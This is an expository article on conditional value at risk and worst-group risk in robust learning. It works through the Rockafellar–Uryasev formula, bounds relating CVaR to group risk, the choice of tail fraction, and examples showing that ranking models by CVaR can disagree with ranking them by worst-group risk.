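# Conditional value at risk and worst-group risk in robust learning

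## Losses, groups and the two measures of risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a model's average loss on the fraction of examples where its loss is highest. Worst-group risk is the model's highest average loss on any group in the population, such as speakers with one accent or patients at one hospital. Both measures belong to robust learning, the part of machine learning that deals with models that perform well on average but badly in some cases. Computing worst-group risk requires knowing each example's group. CVaR can be computed from the losses alone, so researchers use it as a stand-in for worst-group risk when they train models, choose between them and report on them.

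The task is to train and choose a classifier that does well on every group when group labels are missing or scarce.

### The running case

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photographed birds onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds have water behind them and 95% of the landbirds have land. The background is therefore spuriously correlated with the label, meaning that it usually predicts the label but has nothing to do with what makes a bird a waterbird. Crossing bird type with background gives four groups, and the rarest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images (about 1.2%).

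The group labels in Waterbirds are known because Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds. Group labels are seldom so readily available in real data. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, point out that privacy concerns often rule out recording demographic information, and that lenders in the United States may not ask applicants about race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules. Labeling is also expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) note in *Just Train Twice* that to label online comments by the people they mention, someone has to read each comment and mark every identity in it. They study a common compromise, in which the training data has no group labels and a much smaller validation set has them.

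### Average risk and worst-group risk

A loss measures how badly a model does on one example. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Because this loss changes in jumps, gradient-based training can't use it, and practitioners train on a smooth surrogate instead. The usual surrogate is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1.

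Write $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $z$ for an example with its label, and $\ell(\theta; z)$ for the loss. The average risk and the worst-group risk are

$$R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta; z)], \qquad R_{\max}(\theta) = \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(\theta; z) \mid z \text{ in group } g].$$

With zero-one loss, $R_{\max}$ is one minus the worst-group accuracy, which most experiments report. A model from Liu and colleagues, trained in the ordinary way, shows how much the two risks can differ on Waterbirds. The shares below follow from the 95/5 split and waterbirds' 23% share of the training images.

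| Group | Share of training images | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | about 73% | 99.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | about 22% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on water | about 4% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | about 1% | 72.6% |

The average accuracy is 97.3%, so the average risk is 0.027. The worst-group risk is 0.274, ten times as high. When the groups split the population without overlap, the average risk is the sum of the group risks, each weighted by the group's share, so a group with a share of 1% has little effect on it. If this model misclassified every waterbird on land, its average accuracy would still be above 96%.

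The parameters are fitted on the training set. The validation set, which is held out from training, is used for model selection, which includes choosing when to stop training, which hyperparameters to use and which method to prefer. The test set gives the final estimate. Selecting a model by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels is called oracle selection.

In Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues skewed only the training set. In the validation and test sets, half of each bird type appears on each background, so that the rare groups have enough images for a stable estimate. Waterbirds on land are about 1% of the training data but, if bird types keep their proportions, roughly 11% of the validation data, so a tail fraction that matches the group in one set is far off in the other. When they report average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight the group accuracies by the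 training proportions. Without that weighting, the model in the table would have an average accuracy of around 86%.

### Groups that partition and groups that overlap

The four Waterbirds groups form a partition, since every image belongs to exactly one. Groups can also overlap. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, give the example of two protected features, race (White or Others) and sex. These features can define four groups that partition the population (White men, White women, other men, other women) or four that overlap (White, Others, male, female).

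The worst-group risk depends on the choice of groups, so it is hard to interpret without a list of them. The risk for White people is a weighted average of the risks for White men and White women, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two. The maximum over the overlapping groups is therefore never higher than the maximum over the partition, and a model can look acceptable on race and on sex while doing badly on one combination of them.

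Four more datasets recur in the experiments:

- CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities; the model predicts whether the hair is blond, gender is the spurious attribute, and the rarest of the four groups is blond men, with 1,387 images.
- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another; words such as "never" go with contradiction in the training data, and label crossed with negation gives six groups.
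- CivilComments-WILDS asks whether an online comment is toxic; its 16 overlapping groups pair each of eight demographic identities with each label.
- COMPAS is a table of criminal defendants with 5,049 training records, on which the model predicts reoffending; Zhai and colleagues use the four overlapping groups of race and sex.

### From average training to worst-case training

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM): find the parameters with the lowest average loss on the training set. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) replaces the one training distribution with a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions around it and minimises the loss on the worst of them:

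$$\min_{\theta}\ \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[\ell(\theta; z)].$$

The shifts that DRO protects against depend on which distributions are in $\mathcal{Q}$. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, DRO is the same as ERM. A very wide set protects against many shifts, but it can produce a model tuned to a worst case that would never occur.

In group DRO, the set contains every mixture of the known groups, in any proportions. A mixture's average loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture puts all its weight on the worst group, and the objective becomes $R_{\max}$. Group DRO thus minimises worst-group risk directly, but it needs a group label on every training example. Its usual form also assumes that each example belongs to exactly one group. On CivilComments-WILDS, Liu and colleagues could not apply it to the 16 overlapping groups,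 so they used four groups instead, defined by the label and whether a comment mentions any of the identities.

CVaR DRO uses no groups. Its objective is the CVaR of the individual losses.

### CVaR in three forms

Take a tail fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and ten images with these cross-entropy losses:

0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4

Their mean is 0.66. Let $\alpha$ be 0.2.

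Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the tail set, which is the share $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses. For example, with ten images and $\alpha = 1/5$, the tail set contains two images. If their losses are 1.6 and 2.4, CVaR is 2.0.

**The worst reweighting.** In an ordinary average over $n$ examples, each has weight $1/n$. Now let an adversary choose new weights $q_i$ that make the average as high as possible, on the condition that no example's weight grows by a factor of more than $1/\alpha$:

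$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \max_{q}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,\ell_i \quad \text{with}\quad q_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i q_i = 1,\quad q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}.$$

Here each weight starts at 0.1 and can grow at most fivefold, to 0.5. The adversary does best by putting 0.5 on each of the two highest losses, which uses up all the weight and gives 0.5 × 2.4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 2.0. In this form, CVaR is an instance of DRO, with $\mathcal{Q}$ as the set of permitted reweightings.

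**The minimisation formula.** The version that most training code builds on comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, a manuscript that appeared in the *Journal of Risk* the following year:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{t}\ \Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell - t)_+\big] \Big\}.$$

$(\ell - t)_+$ is the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold $t$, or zero if it does not. At $t = 1$, two losses exceed the threshold, by 0.6 and 1.4. The mean excess over all ten images is 0.2, dividing by 0.2 gives 1, and adding $t$ gives 2.0. No other threshold gives a lower value. For example, $t = 0$ gives 3.3, $t = 0.5$ gives 2.15 and $t = 2.4$ gives 2.4.

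The minimum over thresholds equals the average over the tail because the best threshold is the one that cuts off the tail set. Raising $t$ by a small step increases the first term by that step and decreases the second by the step times the share of losses above $t$, divided by $\alpha$. The two changes cancel exactly when the share above $t$ equals $\alpha$. In the example, any $t$ from 0.8 to 1.6 cuts off the tail set, and the formula gives 2.0 for every $t$ in that range.

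With this formula, one can minimise over $\theta$ and $t$ together without first finding the tail set. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that the joint problem is convex whenever the loss is convex in the parameters and the set of allowed parameters is convex. A neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters, but the formula still holds.

If $\alpha$ is 0.25, the tail set is two and a half images. The reweighting form handles the half image by capping each weight at 0.4, so the top two losses get 0.4 each, the third gets the remaining 0.2, and CVaR is 1.76. The definition usual in finance, the expected loss given that the loss is at or above the threshold, can differ from CVaR on finite data. For $\alpha = 0.2$, Rockafellar and Uryasev take the threshold to be the lowest value that 80% of losses do not exceed, which here is 0.8. The image with loss 0.8 then counts as part of the tail,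 and the average over three images is 1.6 instead of 2.0. They avoid the problem by assuming a continuous loss distribution, in which no single value carries any probability. Ten images do not satisfy that assumption, and neither does a zero-one loss on any number of images.

### The range of α, and a warning about notation

At $\alpha = 1$ no weight can grow, and CVaR is the mean, 0.66. Smaller values of $\alpha$ are stricter. For the ten losses, CVaR is 1.14 at $\alpha = 0.5$, 2.0 at 0.2, and 2.4, the single highest loss, at 0.1 or below. CVaR thus ranges from the ERM objective to the maximum loss, which one mislabelled photograph can determine.

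Many papers use a confidence level, the share of examples outside the tail, instead of the tail fraction, and some of them call that level $\alpha$. Meng and Gower (2023), in *A Model-Based Method for Minimizing CVaR and Beyond*, follow Rockafellar and Uryasev in writing $\beta$ for the confidence level and $\alpha$ for the threshold $t$, so $\beta = 0.9$ means the worst 10% of losses. "CVaR at 0.9" can therefore refer to the worst tenth or the worst nine tenths, which gives 2.4 or 0.72 on the ten losses. The quickest way to tell which is meant is to check the factor in front of the expectation in the minimisation formula. The factor is one over the parameter when the parameter is the tail fraction, as it is everywhere below, and one over one minus the parameter when it is the confidence level.

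### From portfolios to people

CVaR began as a measure of portfolio risk. The established measure was value at risk, the loss that a portfolio will not exceed with, say, 95% probability. Value at risk doesn't show how large the losses in the remaining 5% of cases can be. It can also be higher for two portfolios combined than the sum of their separate values, and it can have many local minima as a function of the holdings, which makes it hard to optimise. CVaR, the average loss in the tail, was already known by names such as mean shortfall when Rockafellar and Uryasev supplied the formula that made it easy to minimise. They said the method would also work outside finance.

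The step to groups of people came through fairness research. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) considered services such as speech recognisers, whose operators know neither the users' groups nor how many groups there are. They aimed to control $R_{\max}$ without this information, and tied the aim to John Rawls's principle of judging an arrangement by how the worst-off fare in it. They also worried that people whom a system serves badly would stop using it and so supply less data, making the next model serve them worse. In one of their simulations, two groups start with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds of ERM hardly anyone from one group remains. To address this, they used DRO with a limit on the average squared change in the weights (a chi-square ball), whereas CVaR limits the largest weight.

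Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treated both choices as members of one family and described CVaR as the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of size $\alpha$. If a subpopulation makes up a share of at least $\alpha$, no example can be more than $1/\alpha$ times as common within it as in the whole population, so the subpopulation is one of the reweightings that CVaR allows. A named group with at least that share is one such subpopulation, so CVaR can serve as an upper bound on worst-group risk.

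## When CVaR bounds the worst-group risk

If every group makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the population, no group's average loss can exceed CVaR at $\alpha$:

$$R_{\max}(\theta) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta).$$

The bound holds because averaging over one group is a reweighting that CVaR allows. For a group with share $p$, examples outside the group get weight zero, and each example inside has its weight multiplied by $1/p$. Because $p \ge \alpha$, that factor is at most the cap of $1/\alpha$, so the group's average loss is at most CVaR. This is true of every group, including the worst one.

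In the ten-image example, suppose the images with losses 2.4 and 0.4 form a group. The group's share is 0.2, so the weight on each of its images rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and its average loss is 1.4. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 2.0, because the adversary can replace the image with loss 0.4 by the one with loss 1.6.

Acerbi and Tasche (2002) proved this bound for any event with probability at least $\alpha$, before it was used in machine learning. Their paper, *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, also showed that expected shortfall, as they define it, is the same as CVaR. The losses need not be continuous, and the bound also allows negative losses.

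### Groups that overlap and groups that nobody has named

The proof treats each group separately, so the groups can overlap and need not cover the population. It also uses no group labels. A single CVaR value therefore bounds the average loss of every group with a share of at least $\alpha$, including groups nobody has identified. Duchi and colleagues rely on this when they aim to control performance on all subpopulations of a given size.

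Membership can even be a matter of degree. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define a subpopulation as any distribution that can be mixed with another to give the whole population, with a share of at least $\alpha$ in the mixture. A recording that is equally likely to come from speakers of two accents can then count partly towards each. An example is still at most $1/\alpha$ times as common in such a subpopulation as in the whole population, so the same proof applies.

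In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply CVaR to groups of tasks rather than people. They study whether AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools get worse at tasks they used to handle well. The loss is the size of the change in expected reward on such a task. If its CVaR at $\alpha$ is at most $\delta$, the average loss is at most $\delta$ on every kind of task that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of these tasks, whether or not anyone has defined that kind.

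Intersections of groups can fall outside the guarantee. Suppose women are 20% of a population and a third of the women are White. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ bounds the risk for women, but White women are under 7% of the population, so the bound does not apply to them.

The two sides of the inequality must also be computed on the same data. CVaR on the training set bounds the groups' average losses on the training set. A network that has memorised its training examples can have a training CVaR close to zero and still do badly on new examples from a small group.

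### The chi-square bound above it

Hashimoto and colleagues had earlier bounded group risk with their chi-square ball. Write $w$ for the factor by which an example's weight changes. Zhai and colleagues put the two bounds in order:

$$R_{\max} \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \le R_{\chi^2,\rho}, \qquad \rho = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\frac{1}{\alpha} - 1\Big)^2.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the smallest group, and $R_{\chi^2,\rho}$ is the highest average loss under any reweighting with $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[(w-1)^2] \le \rho$. A ball of this radius contains every reweighting that CVaR permits, so the chi-square risk is at least as high as CVaR. (Hashimoto and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, so their radius is $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$.)

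The second inequality requires $\alpha \le 1/2$. Dropping an example changes its factor by 1, which is more than $1/\alpha - 1$ when $\alpha > 1/2$, so the ball can be too small. The condition always holds when two or more groups partition the population.

For small $\alpha$ the problem is the opposite one, and the radius is much larger than it has to be. The factors are at most $1/\alpha$ and average 1, so $\mathbb{E}[w^2] \le 1/\alpha$, and

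$$\mathbb{E}[(w-1)^2] = \mathbb{E}[w^2] - 1 \le \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

A radius of $\tfrac12(1/\alpha - 1)$ is therefore enough for any $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.01$ this radius is 49.5, while the formula of Zhai and colleagues gives 4,900.5. On the ten losses with $\alpha = 0.2$, their radius is 8, which lets the adversary put all the weight on the single worst image, so the chi-square risk is 2.4. The smaller radius, 2, gives a chi-square risk of about 2.06, just above the CVaR of 2.0.

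CVaR therefore always bounds group risk at least as tightly as the chi-square ball does. Hashimoto and colleagues chose the chi-square ball because it was easy to optimise and did better in their experiments than the alternatives they tried.

### When α is larger than the group

Now take a group that makes up 1% of the population and has a loss of 1 on every example, while everyone else has zero loss. Set $\alpha$ to 0.2. The tail set contains the whole group plus another 19% of the population with zero loss, so

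$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.2} = \frac{0.01 \times 1 + 0.19 \times 0}{0.2} = 0.05.$$

The worst-group risk is 1. To isolate the group, the adversary would have to multiply its weights by 100, and the cap is 5.

A weaker bound survives if losses are non-negative. Suppose the group's share $p$ is at most $\alpha$, and write $R_g$ for its average loss. The adversary can multiply every weight in the group by $1/\alpha$, which uses up $p/\alpha$ of the total weight, and spread the rest over other examples, where the loss is at least zero. The resulting average is at least $(p/\alpha) R_g$, and CVaR is at least as high as that, so

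$$R_g \le \frac{\alpha}{p}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha.$$

In the example the factor is 20, and 20 × 0.05 equals the group's loss of 1, so the factor can't be made smaller without further assumptions.

At $\alpha = 1$, the formula bounds a group's risk by the average risk divided by the group's share. Cai and colleagues also give this version and note that it becomes less informative as the group shrinks. For the ordinary Waterbirds model, dividing the average error of 0.027 by the 1.2% share of waterbirds on land gives a bound of about 2.3, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

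The version with CVaR is never worse than that, because $\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ is the tail set's contribution to the average loss and, with non-negative losses, can't exceed that average. Likewise, a smaller tail set contributes no more than a larger one, so $p\,\mathrm{CVaR}_p \le \alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$. If the individual losses are still available, it is therefore better to recompute CVaR at $p$ than to multiply the old value by $\alpha/p$.

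### How far CVaR can be above the worst-group risk

An upper bound can be correct and still be a poor estimate. For groups that partition the population, each with a share of at least $\alpha$, and for non-negative losses, the possible range is

$$R_{\max} \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \le \frac{R_{\max}}{\alpha}.$$

The right-hand side follows from two bounds. The tail set contributes at most the whole average loss, so $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \le R/\alpha$. The average risk $R$ is a weighted average of the group risks, so $R \le R_{\max}$.

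Both ends of the range can occur, even with the same distribution of losses. Let $\alpha$ be 0.01, and suppose 1% of the examples have a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of zero, so CVaR is 1. If the examples with loss 1 are exactly the members of one group, the worst-group risk is also 1. If they are spread evenly across the groups, the worst-group risk is 0.01. CVaR depends only on the distribution of losses, so it cannot distinguish a model that fails on every example in one group from a model that fails on 1% of each group.

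The upper limit can fail when groups overlap. Take three equally common examples with losses 1, 0 and 1, and two groups, one containing the first two examples and the other the last two. Each group has a share of 2/3 and a risk of 0.5. CVaR at $\alpha = 2/3$ is 1, which exceeds $0.5/(2/3) = 0.75$. The limit still holds if some of the overlapping groups form a partition of the data, as White and Others do in COMPAS.

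### The gap for one group

How close CVaR comes to a particular group's risk depends on how well the tail set matches the group. Take a group $G$ with a share of exactly $\alpha$, and let $T$ be the tail set, which has the same share. (If several examples tie at the threshold, choose any of them to fill up $T$.) Examples in both sets contribute equally to the two averages and cancel. What remains is the part of $T$ outside $G$ and the part of $G$ outside $T$. These two parts have the same mass, which we can call $m$, because the two sets have equal size and share the same overlap. Hence

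$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - R_G = \frac{m}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\ell \mid T \setminus G] - \mathbb{E}[\ell \mid G \setminus T]\Big).$$

If $m$ is zero, the sets coincide and the gap is zero. Otherwise, $m/\alpha$ is the fraction of the tail set that lies outside the group, and the bracket is the amount by which losses in that part of the tail set exceed the losses of group members left out of the tail set. The bracket is never negative because every loss in the tail set is at least as high as every loss outside it.

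For the group with losses 2.4 and 0.4, the tail set contains 2.4 and 1.6. Half of the tail set is from outside the group, so the gap is 0.5 × (1.6 − 0.4) = 0.6, which equals 2.0 − 1.4.

The gap is zero when the group contains every example with a loss above the threshold and none with a loss below it. It doesn't matter which examples exactly at the threshold are in the group. Acerbi and Tasche also showed that, for a group with a share above $\alpha$, CVaR equals the group's risk only if every example in the group has the highest loss in the population.

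Hashimoto and colleagues had similarly argued, informally, that their chi-square bound should be tight when losses vary much more between groups than within them. In their example, the model is a single number $\theta$, and the loss on a data point is its distance from $\theta$. Nine tenths of the points belong to a group around −1, and the rest to a group around 1. If every point sat at its group's centre, all members of a group would have the same loss, and CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ would equal the worst-group risk for every $\theta$.

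Real groups are rarely so uniform. Every group, such as waterbirds on land, contains both easy and difficult photographs. Hashimoto and colleagues worried most about a group with a low average loss and a high-loss tail about as large as the smallest group. Mislabelled examples can produce the same pattern. Suppose a group with a 1% share has an average loss of 1, and another 1% of the population, scattered over the other groups, is mislabelled and has a loss of 4. If no other loss reaches 4, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ is 4 and the gap is 3. Halving every loss in the first group would leave CVaR at 4.

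For a group whose share $p$ is larger than $\alpha$, there is a second source of looseness:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - R_G = \big(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - \mathrm{CVaR}_p\big) + \big(\mathrm{CVaR}_p - R_G\big).$$

The first part comes from using a stricter tail fraction than the group requires, and the second from the mismatch between the group and the tail set at $p$. For example, suppose four of the ten images form a group, with losses of 2.4, 1.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and an average loss of 1.15. CVaR is 2.0 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and 1.325 at $\alpha = 0.4$, so 0.675 of the total gap of 0.85 comes from the choice of $\alpha$ and is avoidable.

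### Setting α from the smallest group

If the aim is a bound, the procedure is short:

1. List the groups to protect, including any intersections that matter.
2. Find each group's share in the data on which you will compute CVaR. Without group labels, a small labelled sample or outside statistics such as a census can give an estimate.
3. Set $\alpha$ to the smallest of these shares, or a little lower if the shares are uncertain.

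Li and colleagues want a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, to work well for patients of every race aged 50 or over. The smallest of these groups makes up 5% of the data, so they set $\alpha$ to 0.05. They use the named groups only to choose $\alpha$, and the bound also covers any other group that makes up at least 5% of the data.

The second step matters for Waterbirds, where $\alpha$ has to be about 0.011 on the training set but can be about ten times as large on the more balanced validation set.

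When nobody can say which groups matter, Li and colleagues fix the highest acceptable loss and find the smallest $\alpha$ at which the worst-case risk stays within that limit. The smaller this $\alpha$ is, the more robust the model. Their risk is the CVaR of losses averaged over people with the same attributes, but the method also works for individual losses. With the ten images and a limit of 1.5, the smallest $\alpha$ is 0.33, so any group with at least a third of the images has an average loss of at most 1.5.

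For a guarantee, setting $\alpha$ too low is safer than setting it too high. If $\alpha$ is too high, the bound can fail, and the failure can't be detected from the CVaR value. With non-negative losses, a group half the size of $\alpha$ can have a risk of up to twice CVaR. If $\alpha$ is too low, the bound still holds but is looser, since CVaR never falls as $\alpha$ shrinks. Halving $\alpha$ at most doubles CVaR when losses are non-negative. Acerbi and Tasche also proved that CVaR is continuous in $\alpha$, so a slight misjudgement of a group's share can't change the value abruptly.

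A small $\alpha$ requires more computation, because fewer examples determine the result. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) showed for convex losses that the number of gradient evaluations its method needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, and that no method can avoid this growth in the worst case. The paper also studied CVaR calculated on random batches of $n$ examples, as most training code does. The batch value is too low on average, by an amount that can be of order $1/\sqrt{\alpha n}$ times the range of the loss. With $\alpha = 0.011$ and batches of 128, the tail set of a batch is one or two images. An average of batch values can therefore lie below the worst-group risk even when $\alpha$ is correct, although in Levy and colleagues' experiments the error became negligible with batches as small as 10.

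Researchers who train with CVaR often don't set $\alpha$ this way. Liu and colleagues motivate CVaR DRO by the bound with $\alpha$ set to the smallest group's share, but then tune $\alpha$ as a hyperparameter. On CelebA, where Zhai and colleagues put the smallest group's share at about 0.008, the $\alpha$ that worked best for them was 0.1. With this $\alpha$, the theory guarantees only that the group's risk is at most about 12 times CVaR.

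### What minimising the bound guarantees

Zhai and colleagues conclude from their two inequalities that "minimizing either of them guarantees a small worst-case risk". This is true only if the minimum is small. If training ends with a CVaR of 0.1, no sufficiently large group has an average loss above 0.1. If it ends with a CVaR of 3, the worst-group risk could be anything up to 3, even if no other model has a lower CVaR.

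A lower CVaR is not evidence of a lower worst-group risk either. CVaR could fall from 3 to 2 while the worst-group risk rises from 1 to 1.5, and the inequality would hold throughout. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022) make a similar error in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*. They train on data where only some examples have group labels, and minimise the worst-group risk under the least favourable group assignment of the unlabelled examples. Their objective is an upper bound on the group DRO objective with the true labels, and they write that optimising it guarantees that the true objective is optimised too. But the bound guarantees only that the true objective is no higher than the value reached. They also use known group proportions to rule out some assignments, which is sounder because it can bring the bound closer to the true value.

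A little label noise can prevent any model from reaching a small CVaR. Suppose that in a two-class problem with cross-entropy loss, a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped at random, and $\alpha$ is no larger than $2\varepsilon$. The adversary can multiply the weight of every flipped example by $1/(2\varepsilon)$, which is within the cap, and shrink the other weights so that flipped and unflipped examples each have half the total. Under these weights, both labels are equally likely whatever the image shows, so no model can have an average loss below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. CVaR is therefore at least $\log 2$ for every model, and a model that always gives each class a probability of 50% achieves exactly that. With the Waterbirds value of $\alpha = 0.011$, flipping about 0.6% of the labels would be enough to impose this bound.

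Zhai and colleagues recognised the problem of outliers, and their own method, DORO, discards the share $\varepsilon$ of examples with the highest losses before computing CVaR on the rest. They proved a corresponding bound for training data in which at most a share $\varepsilon$ is corrupt. If the mean squared loss on clean data is at most $\sigma^2$, the worst-group risk on clean data is at most the larger of two numbers: three times the DORO risk, and

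$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}.$$

Training can reduce the first number, but the second depends mainly on the noise and the group size. With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, the second number is about 30. Reducing it to 1 would require $\varepsilon$ to be about 0.00001, or one corrupt example in 90,000.

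## Why the lowest CVaR need not give the lowest worst-group risk

CVaR can fall while worst-group risk rises, because an upper bound need not rank models in the same order as the quantity it bounds. If the groups partition the population, each has a share of at least $\alpha$ and losses are non-negative, worst-group risk lies between $\alpha\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$ and $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha$. The model with the lower CVaR is therefore certain to have the lower worst-group risk if the other model's CVaR is more than $1/\alpha$ times as high. That is a tenfold difference at $\alpha = 0.1$ and a ninetyfold difference at the Waterbirds training value of 0.011. Two checkpoints from the same training run will rarely differ by that much.

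### Two models ranked in opposite orders

Suppose group A is 90% of the population and group B is 10%, and let $\alpha$ be 0.1. Model P's loss is constant within each group. Model Q has a lower loss than P on group B and on most of group A, but a high loss on examples from A that make up 10% of the whole population, perhaps because they are mislabelled.

| | Share of population | Model P | Model Q |
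|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on most of group A | 80% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Loss on the rest of group A | 10% | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Loss on group B | 10% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Average risk | | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average loss of group A | | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Worst-group risk | | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| CVaR at 0.1 | | 1.0 | 1.5 |

Group B is the worst group under both models, and its risk under Q is half its risk under P. The models have the same average risk, but CVaR is lower for P.

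CVaR and worst-group risk rank P and Q differently because the tail set changes. Under P, the tail set is group B, so CVaR equals the worst-group risk. Under Q, it consists only of the high-loss part of group A, so CVaR is 1.0 above the worst-group risk. From P to Q, the worst-group risk falls by 0.5 but the gap between the two measures grows by 1.0, so CVaR rises by 0.5. Ranking by CVaR gives the wrong order whenever the gap changes in the opposite direction to the worst-group risk and by a larger amount.

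Once group B is out of the tail set, its losses hardly affect CVaR. Under Q, B's loss could fall to 0.1 or rise to 1.4 and CVaR would still be 1.5. Training on CVaR from that point would reduce only the losses in group A's tail. Hashimoto and colleagues worried most about this case, because training then helps the group that is already doing well.

If Q's loss on most of group A is lowered from 0.1 to 0.03, group A's average loss under Q becomes 0.19, slightly below its 0.20 under P. Q now has a lower average loss than P in both groups and overall. But CVaR is still 1.5 for Q and 1.0 for P, so anyone choosing by CVaR would pick P.

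### Exchanging losses between groups

CVaR depends only on the distribution of losses, a property that *Supervised Learning with General Risk Functionals* (2022) calls law invariance. Average risk, the variance of the loss, the maximum loss and the chi-square risk are also law-invariant. Worst-group risk is not, because it depends on which group each loss comes from.

The ten images show how much this can matter. As before, let the two with losses 2.4 and 0.4 form one group, and let the other eight form a second. The worst-group risk is then 1.4. Now exchange losses between the groups:

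- If the image with loss 0.4 trades losses with the one at 1.6, the first group has losses of 2.4 and 1.6, and the worst-group risk rises to 2.0.
- If instead the image with loss 2.4 trades with one at 0.1, the first group's average falls to 0.25. The other eight images become the worst group, with an average of 0.76.

The ten losses have a CVaR of 2.0 however they are divided into a group of two and a group of eight. Worst-group risk depends on the division, and ranges from 0.66, about the average loss, to 2.0, the CVaR.

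Retraining can have the same effect as an exchange, since a new model often does better on some examples and worse on others. Exchanging group B's losses under model P with those of a tenth of the population, drawn from group A, leaves CVaR at 1.0 but lowers worst-group risk from 1.0 to 0.29. If the new model's highest losses then rise from 1.0 to 1.01, its CVaR is higher than P's, even though it is far better for group B.

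Neither changing $\alpha$ nor replacing CVaR with another summary of the loss distribution can fix this, because an exchange leaves that distribution unchanged. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022), a survey, observes that when one distribution of outcomes dominates another, the choice of risk measure matters less, because most sensible measures rank the two the same way. Worst-group risk can still rank them the other way. Suppose the first model's worst-group risk on the ten images is 0.76, as in the second exchange above. A second model has the same losses, each reduced by 10%, but they fall on different images, so that the two highest, 2.16 and 1.44, are both in the group of two. Its average loss is lower and so is its CVaR at every $\alpha$, but its worst-group risk is 1.8.

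CVaR is still the tightest upper bound on worst-group risk that the losses alone can give, even though it can't rank models reliably. Acerbi and Tasche considered a random variable's worst average over events more probable than $\alpha$, and proved that CVaR is the highest value this average can take among all random variables with the same distribution. So if we know only the loss distribution and that every group has a share of at least $\alpha$, a group's risk could be as high as CVaR, and any smaller bound could fail.

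### What the CVaR minimiser still guarantees

Write $\theta_C$ for the model with the lowest CVaR and $\theta^*$ for the model with the lowest worst-group risk. Under the same conditions as before (a partition, shares of at least $\alpha$ and non-negative losses),

$$R_{\max}(\theta_C) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta_C) \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta^*) \le \frac{R_{\max}(\theta^*)}{\alpha}.$$

The first step holds because CVaR is an upper bound on worst-group risk, and the second because no model has a lower CVaR than $\theta_C$. The third holds because a model's CVaR is at most $1/\alpha$ times its worst-group risk. The model with the lowest CVaR therefore has a worst-group risk of at most $1/\alpha$ times the lowest achievable.

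For P and Q the ratio is 2, and the guarantee allows up to 10. Other pairs of models come close to that limit. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.99 on everyone in group B and zero on everyone in A, while another has a loss of 1 on a tenth of each group and zero on everyone else. The first model has the lower CVaR, 0.99 against 1, but its worst-group risk is 0.99, against 0.1 for the second.

A factor of $1/\alpha$ is weak, and ordinary training has the same guarantee when $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share. Let $\theta_E$ be the model with the lowest average risk. A group's risk is at most the average risk divided by the group's share, so

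$$R_{\max}(\theta_E) \le \frac{R(\theta_E)}{\alpha} \le \frac{R(\theta^*)}{\alpha} \le \frac{R_{\max}(\theta^*)}{\alpha}.$$

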